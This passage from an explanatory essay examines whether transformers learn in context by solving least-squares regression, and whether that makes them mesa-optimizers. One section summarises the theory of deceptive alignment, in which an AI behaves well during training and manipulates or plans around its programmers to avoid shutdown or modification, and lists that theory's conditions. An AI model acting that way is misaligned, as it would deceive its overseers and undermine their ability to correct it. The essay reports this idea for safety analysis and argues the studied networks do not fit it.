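*Depth Memory* (González-Martínez, Nazari and colleagues, 2026) applies the original recursion, recursive least squares, over the layers of a network instead of the positions in a text. For each token separately, the keys and values come from the outputs of successive layers, and later layers can query the fitted map to retrieve what earlier ones computed. The recursion's main drawback, that it must run sequentially, does not matter here because a network has to evaluate its layers one after another anyway. At 400 million and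 1.5 billion parameters, the method gave lower perplexity than standard residual connections and two recent alternatives. However, it does not involve learning from the context, because the regression never combines different tokens.

Chattopadhyay, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Priming*, used ridge regression in models with 8 and 32 billion parameters. They started from Qwen3, a family of trained transformers, and replaced half of the attention layers with Gated KalmaNet layers. They first trained the modified model to imitate the original and then trained it further on text. For the 8-billion-parameter model, this training used fewer than 150 billion tokens, compared with 36 trillion for the original.

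The 32-billion-parameter version generates text up to 2.3 times as fast as the original Qwen3 at a context of 128,000 tokens, and users can lower the number of solver steps from 30 to 10 without retraining. The model also scored 3.8 points higher than the original on reasoning tests. An unmodified Qwen3 with the same additional training did about equally well, so the new layers do not explain that gain.

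Chattopadhyay and colleagues also compared different replacement layers under identical conditions. At 8 billion parameters, the long-context average was 48.6 with Gated KalmaNet, 48.4 with Gated DeltaNet and 47.0 with Mamba2. The transformer scored less than two points higher than Gated KalmaNet. Solving the regression problem made more difference on individual tasks, where Gated KalmaNet's relative gain over Gated DeltaNet was 4.6% on synthetic recall and 7.5% on ranking passages.

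### Do softmax transformers learn the same thing from text?

The Qwen3 experiment shows that half of the attention layers can be replaced, but it doesn't show whether they had been solving least squares or computing something else. Replacing them with Mamba2 layers, which only add up key-value products and let them fade, worked nearly as well. The researchers also selected the layers that were easiest to replace and retrained the whole network afterwards.

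MesaNet's results show that a built-in solver is useful in a language model and that training produces keys and values that make it useful. As with the synthetic tasks, these results do not show how ordinary transformers work, and none of these comparisons examines the internal computations of a softmax transformer trained on text.

The recall gap counts against a strong version of the least-squares account, in which in-context learning in language models consists only of fitting linear maps of this kind. If that were true, an exact solver should do at least as well as softmax attention, but MesaNet scores more than ten points lower on recall. Softmax transformers must therefore also use their context in ways that a fixed-size linear fit cannot reproduce.

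## Does this make in-context learning a case of mesa-optimization?

In December 2022, von Oswald and colleagues suggested that training a transformer to predict the next token is closely related to meta-learning, or learning how to learn. Their paper started an argument on an AI safety forum, where David A. Dalrymple (davidad) called the result "strong empirical evidence that mesa-optimizers are real in practice". nostalgebraist objected that calling such a network an optimizer was vacuous. The dispute was more about what counts as an optimizer than about what the network computes.

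Hubinger and colleagues' 2019 paper defines a mesa-optimizer as a system found by training that searches through candidates and scores them by an explicitly represented objective. The reconstructed networks meet some of these conditions better than others.

### Did training find the algorithm?

The linear networks and standard transformers started from random weights, and their training loss rewarded only accurate predictions, not gradient steps or preconditioning. Yet after training, the layers appear to lower a loss, L_t, that researchers can write down. In their revised paper, von Oswald and colleagues say that training in effect discovered a "declarative node", a network component defined by the problem its output solves rather than by the steps it takes. They argue that training produced an optimization algorithm rather than another possible solution partly because least squares suits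 these tasks and partly because transformers can approximate it efficiently.

The researchers' design choices made this outcome much more likely. They drew a new matrix for every sequence, and without that variety the signs of the algorithm disappeared. Linear attention can only build linear models from its context, so the architecture of those networks already supplied part of the solution. These choices don't disqualify the networks, because the definition requires only that training found the optimizer, but they make the discovery less surprising than it would be in a network trained on arbitrary data.

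### Does the network search?

With ten-dimensional observations, the possible maps Φ form a 100-dimensional space, and K steps of gradient descent move through it. Hubinger and colleagues count ordinary training as a search, although it also just follows a gradient, so several such steps inside a network should count too. A single linear attention layer is a borderline case because it takes one step from a stored map without testing whether the new map is better. An exact formula is even harder to classify as a search, since it computes the best map without trying any others.

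It is also unclear what a deep network would be searching through. The standard transformers have only 40 numbers per position, too few to hold a 10 × 10 map. If they follow Proposition 2, the quantity that changes from layer to layer is the ten-dimensional vector x, and the layers minimize

½xᵀA_t x − s_tᵀx.

This function does not contain the targets s_{i+1}. But K rounds of this procedure give the same prediction as K gradient steps on L_t, so the network can equally well be described as lowering the prediction error of a linear map. If the network represented its objective explicitly, it should be possible to tell from its internals which of the two functions it is minimizing, but the weights and activations examined so far do not settle this.

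### Can one point the solver at another objective?

This is close to nostalgebraist's complaint, which *Paper: Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent*, the forum summary that opened the discussion, quotes at length. The argument contrasts two kinds of program. One takes any function and returns its derivative. The other computes a single fixed function that happens to be the derivative of something. Training software belongs to the first kind, because a user can replace squared error with absolute error and the software works out the new gradient. The layer in Proposition 1 belongs to the second. It computes

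Σ (s_{i+1} − Φ₀s_i)s_iᵀ

for every sequence, and no prompt can make it compute the gradient of a different loss.

If an optimizer need not be able to change its objective, nostalgebraist argues, then every program is an optimizer, because one can always define a function that the program's actual behavior maximizes. On this view, it is still meaningful to say that the network implements gradient descent on squared error, as long as the phrase names one fixed procedure and not a general method applied to a particular loss.

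The least-squares account is not vacuous in that sense, because L_t predicted the unusual errors that transformers made on regression prompts, whereas a function made up afterwards to fit a program's behaviour predicts nothing new. The account could also have failed, and it did fail for networks trained on a single shared matrix. But a description can be informative without making its subject an optimizer in any interesting sense. For example, statistical packages contain routines that only solve least squares, and most people would call these routines solvers and wouldn't worry about their goals.

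Lawrence Chan, who wrote the forum summary, accepted that it makes sense to define an optimizer as a search process that one can retarget, but asked what counts as retargeting. A prompt might be able to switch a circuit between minimizing squared error, absolute error and the largest single error, or the switch might require changing a number inside the network. If enough of the circuit has to change, the result is a new circuit. Chan suspected that there is no clear cutoff, just as there is none for what counts as an "agent".

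The trained networks fall somewhere in the middle of this range. Their solver always minimizes squared errors, but earlier layers determine which pairs of values it fits. In the sequence 1, 0.5, 0.25, a head that copies the previous observation creates the pairs (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.25), and an unpenalized fit gives a coefficient of 0.5. If the head instead copied the observation from two steps back, the only pair would be (1, 0.25), and the same solver would return 0.25, the right coefficient for predicting two steps ahead. Guo and colleagues made a related change when they connected the upper layers of a trained transformer to a new first layer. The upper layers solved the regression problems that the new layer supplied.

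Even the form of the loss can change to a limited extent. For absolute error, the first gradient step from Φ = 0 gives

η Σ sign(s_{i+1}) s_iᵀ,

where sign replaces each entry by 1 or −1. A linear attention layer could take this step if an earlier MLP had replaced the targets by their signs. A second step would need the signs of the remaining errors, which linear attention cannot compute. The penalty is more flexible. The linear networks of Vladymyrov and colleagues inferred the noise level from the prompt and regularized accordingly, so the context determined part of what they minimized.

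In most of these examples, however, training or the experimenter does the retargeting. Once training ends, the network has fixed rules for turning observations into inputs, targets and features, and the context only supplies the data. As nostalgebraist pointed out, a circuit with a fixed objective cannot explain in-context learning in real language models if that learning involves working out the objective from the context. The results are relevant if the objective is always the same, such as the error in predicting the next token.

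Even an untrained MesaNet searches for the minimum of an explicit objective, because its designers built a solver into the mesa-layer. Training sets only the keys and values, which determine what the errors in that objective measure. The mesa-layer is therefore not a mesa-optimizer in the strict sense of an optimizer acquired through training. But for anyone worried about systems with objectives that nobody chose, the learned objectives matter more than where the solver came from.

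### When the inner objective leads to mistakes

The inner and outer objectives in these experiments are nearly the same, since both measure the squared error of next-step predictions. Von Oswald and colleagues remark in the 2023 version of their paper that the mesa-objective coincides with the base objective, except that it applies to the linear model inside the network. This leaves little room for the kind of mismatch in Hubinger and colleagues' red-door example.

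The regression prompts still reveal a small mismatch between what the solver minimizes and the base objective. Fitting all neighbouring pairs works well on the training sequences, but on these prompts the false pairs pull the fit towards W*/2. Using W* to predict each y and always predicting zero for each x would give a lower error at both kinds of position. The solver still does its least-squares fit well, but the result is worse on the base objective. This resembles the door example but is harmless. Researchers could foresee the error because they knew what the solver was minimizing.

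### Fitting data and pursuing outcomes

Much of the interest in mesa-optimization comes from fear of systems that pursue goals in the world. In the forum discussion, one commenter accepted that the networks run an internal optimization process but said this was not the important part, because power-seeking and similar dangers depend on what a system optimizes. If the objective does not evaluate the real-world consequences of different outputs, most arguments about dangerous optimizers do not apply. For example, a program that minimizes (x² − 2)² finds a square root of 2, and its objective gives no advantage to doing anything else.

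Others in the thread replied that this changes the subject. The 2019 definition does not mention consequences, and a definition that required power-seeking would exclude ordinary neural network training, the standard example of a base optimizer. Both points are right, and the networks can meet a broad definition of optimizer without having the property that makes some optimizers dangerous.

The formula for L_t contains only observations that have already arrived, and the solver can lower L_t only by changing Φ. During training, the network's prediction doesn't influence the next observation, so choosing a prediction for its effects would not reduce the error. When a model generates a sequence, however, each output becomes part of the later input, so a system that pursued low error as an outcome could produce monotonous sequences that are easy to predict. A least-squares solver does not do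 this, because it treats the observations as fixed and has no term for how the present output will affect later errors.

The gap is widest for deceptive alignment, in which a system behaves well during training so that it can pursue a different goal later. *Deceptive Alignment*, a forum post from the same series as the 2019 definition, explains that such a system might manipulate or plan around its programmers because they could shut it down or decide not to deploy it, which would reduce its influence on the future. The post gives three conditions for deceptive alignment. The system must have an objective that extends across updates to its weights, understand that training is selecting it by some criterion, and expect the threat of modification to end.

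The least-squares networks meet none of these conditions. Their objective L_t does not even extend from one sequence to the next, since each sequence has new data and requires a new fit. Nothing in the reconstructions represents the training process, and such a representation would not help solve a ten-dimensional regression problem.

Still, one participant in the thread observed that the transformer results undercut a possible argument against deceptive alignment. The argument is that deceptive alignment is unlikely because an internal optimization algorithm is too complicated or inefficient for training ever to produce. The participant added that the results don't undercut another sceptical argument, that training may favour optimizers that only fit data over ones that pursue consequences. The participant thought optimizers that pursue consequences were likely to be found in Decision Transformers,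 which learn to produce actions from records of past behaviour and rewards, but knew of no case at the time.

Training's success in finding a least-squares solver shows that learned optimization is possible, but it is little evidence of how readily training would find a planner. Least squares is unusually easy to optimize because it has a single minimum, every small enough gradient step leads towards it, and one linear attention layer can perform such a step. Searching through plans has none of these advantages.

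### Is it Bayesian inference instead?

The same predictions have another description, which von Oswald and colleagues themselves give in the revised paper. They write that the algorithm performs maximum a posteriori inference, which means choosing the most probable explanation of the data after combining it with a prior expectation. Suppose that the noise is Gaussian with variance σ² and that, before any data arrive, the entries of Φ are independent Gaussians with mean zero and variance τ². The negative logarithm of the probability of Φ given the data is then

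(1/2σ²) Σ ‖s_{i+1} − Φs_i‖² + (1/2τ²) ‖Φ‖² + constant.

Multiplying by σ² gives L_t with 1/λ = σ²/τ², apart from the constant. The most probable Φ is therefore the regularized least-squares solution. In this Gaussian case, this solution is also the probability-weighted average of all possible Φ, and predicting with that average gives the lowest expected squared error.

Behaviour alone therefore cannot show whether a network is doing optimization or Bayesian inference. Both descriptions can be true, because Bayesian inference specifies the answer and optimization is a way of reaching it. Recursive least squares, for instance, is Bayesian updating one observation at a time, and σ²R_t measures the remaining uncertainty about each row of Φ. Gradient descent reaches the same answer by a different method, and mesa-optimization is a claim about which method the network uses.

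Regularized least squares and Bayesian inference can give different answers, as they do in the main synthetic task. Von Oswald and colleagues refer to inference under "the correct Bayesian prior", but W* is a random orthogonal matrix, so that prior is not Gaussian. In one dimension, an orthogonal matrix is either 1 or −1. Suppose the first two observations are 1 and 0.5, and the noise variance is 0.25. Regularized least squares with τ² = 1 estimates the coefficient as 0.5/1.25 = 0.4. A Bayesian who knows that only 1 and −1 are possible finds 1 about 55 times as likely as −1. The most probable coefficient is therefore 1, and the probability-weighted average is 0.96.

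The trained networks are closer to least squares than to this better-informed Bayesian. The standard transformers did slightly worse than the hybrid softmax-mesa model, so they fell short of the Bayesian optimum.

Shallow networks provide another contrast. Take a direction in which the past inputs have curvature c, and let b be the corresponding component of the sum of targets times inputs. One gradient step from zero gives the coefficient ηb, while least squares with penalty p gives b/(c + p). The two agree if

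p = 1/η − c.

Describing a one-step network as Bayesian would thus require a penalty that weakens where the inputs vary more. A prior fixed before the data arrive cannot do this, and for c above 1/η the penalty would have to be negative. Gradient descent is the more natural description. The difference between the two descriptions shrinks as depth increases and the network approaches the exact solution.

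The Bayesian description applies both to a network that recognizes one of a few stored matrices and to one that estimates a new matrix, while least squares describes only estimation. But Gibson and colleagues found different circuits for recognizing and estimating, so a description that fits both reveals little about the circuit.

### From synthetic sequences to language models

Von Oswald and colleagues made their broadest claim in the abstract of the 2023 version, which proposed that transformers perform well because their architecture has a bias towards mesa-optimization, and that this might underlie in-context learning in large language models. The abstract also presented the mesa-layer's early language results as support for the hypothesis. Those results only compared performance, because the language models were too hard to reverse-engineer in the same detail. In-context learning was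 measured as the difference in loss between two positions in a text. Any successful use of context increases that difference, including copying a name from an earlier sentence, so a larger difference doesn't establish that a model is solving a least-squares problem.

In the abstract for a 2024 workshop presentation, von Oswald and colleagues kept the broad hypothesis but dropped the sentence about language modelling. In the October 2024 revision, they moved the language experiments to an appendix and made narrower claims. They call the work a "concrete toy model" of mesa-optimization, say that "more work is still needed" outside the controlled setting, and acknowledge that the synthetic sequences lack the deep hierarchical structure of language.

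The revision narrowed the claims but added evidence from synthetic tasks. The 2023 version studied only fully observed linear systems, while the revision also covers partially observed and nonlinear ones. According to a 2023 footnote, converging dynamics led to different inference algorithms, but the revised paper reports signs of least squares in contracting systems too.

The account is harder to apply to language than to the synthetic tasks. If a prompt lists France and Paris, Japan and Tokyo, and then Kenya, regression on the two pairs could not produce "Nairobi" unless the model had already learned that fact in training. The examples mainly indicate which of many possible relationships the prompt is about. A least-squares solver could still contribute, for example by fitting a few coefficients that combine relationships stored in the weights. But the answer would then depend mostly on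 the stored knowledge and on the features that make the problem linear, and the reconstructions of small networks provide little evidence about either.

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, challenge the inference from small experiments to pretrained language models. They object that earlier studies trained networks explicitly for in-context learning, while language models acquire it as a by-product of learning to predict text. They also argue that the hand-written weights in the theoretical work have properties that real language models lack.

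The sequence-prediction experiments only partly answer the first objection. Their networks train on next-step prediction, like language models, but the task still requires learning in context. Predicting ordinary text also benefits from knowing grammar and facts and from recalling earlier passages.

Shen and colleagues then compared in-context learning with gradient descent in LLaMA-7B, a language model trained on natural text. The two responded differently to the order of the examples and changed the model's output probabilities in different ways. Their agreement also varied with the dataset and the number of examples. The version published in 2024 is a position paper, in which they conclude that the equivalence remains an open hypothesis.

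In these experiments, gradient descent means updating the language model's own weights on the examples, so the results count most strongly against the idea that in-context learning imitates fine-tuning. The reconstructed networks instead fit a small temporary model to features that earlier layers have computed, and a language model could do that without behaving as if it had been fine-tuned.

The finding about order is more relevant, since exact least squares gives the same answer whatever the order of its input-target pairs. But it rules out only the simplest version of the account. Binding neighbouring tokens creates false pairs, which change when the examples are reordered. In the original order, the output y_1 becomes the input for the false target x_2, while in the reverse order y_2 becomes the input for x_1. Forgetting, as in MesaNet, would also make the order matter.

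A more direct test would look for the regression problem inside a pretrained model, and von Oswald wrote in the forum discussion that he was looking for a way to do this. The probes used on the small networks depended on knowing the data. Researchers had generated every s_t, so they could calculate A_t⁻¹s_t and check whether the activations contained it. In a language model, the inputs and targets of any inner regression would be learned features that differ in each head and layer. Researchers would first have to identify these features, then change them to see whether the model's prediction shifts as a least-squares fit would.
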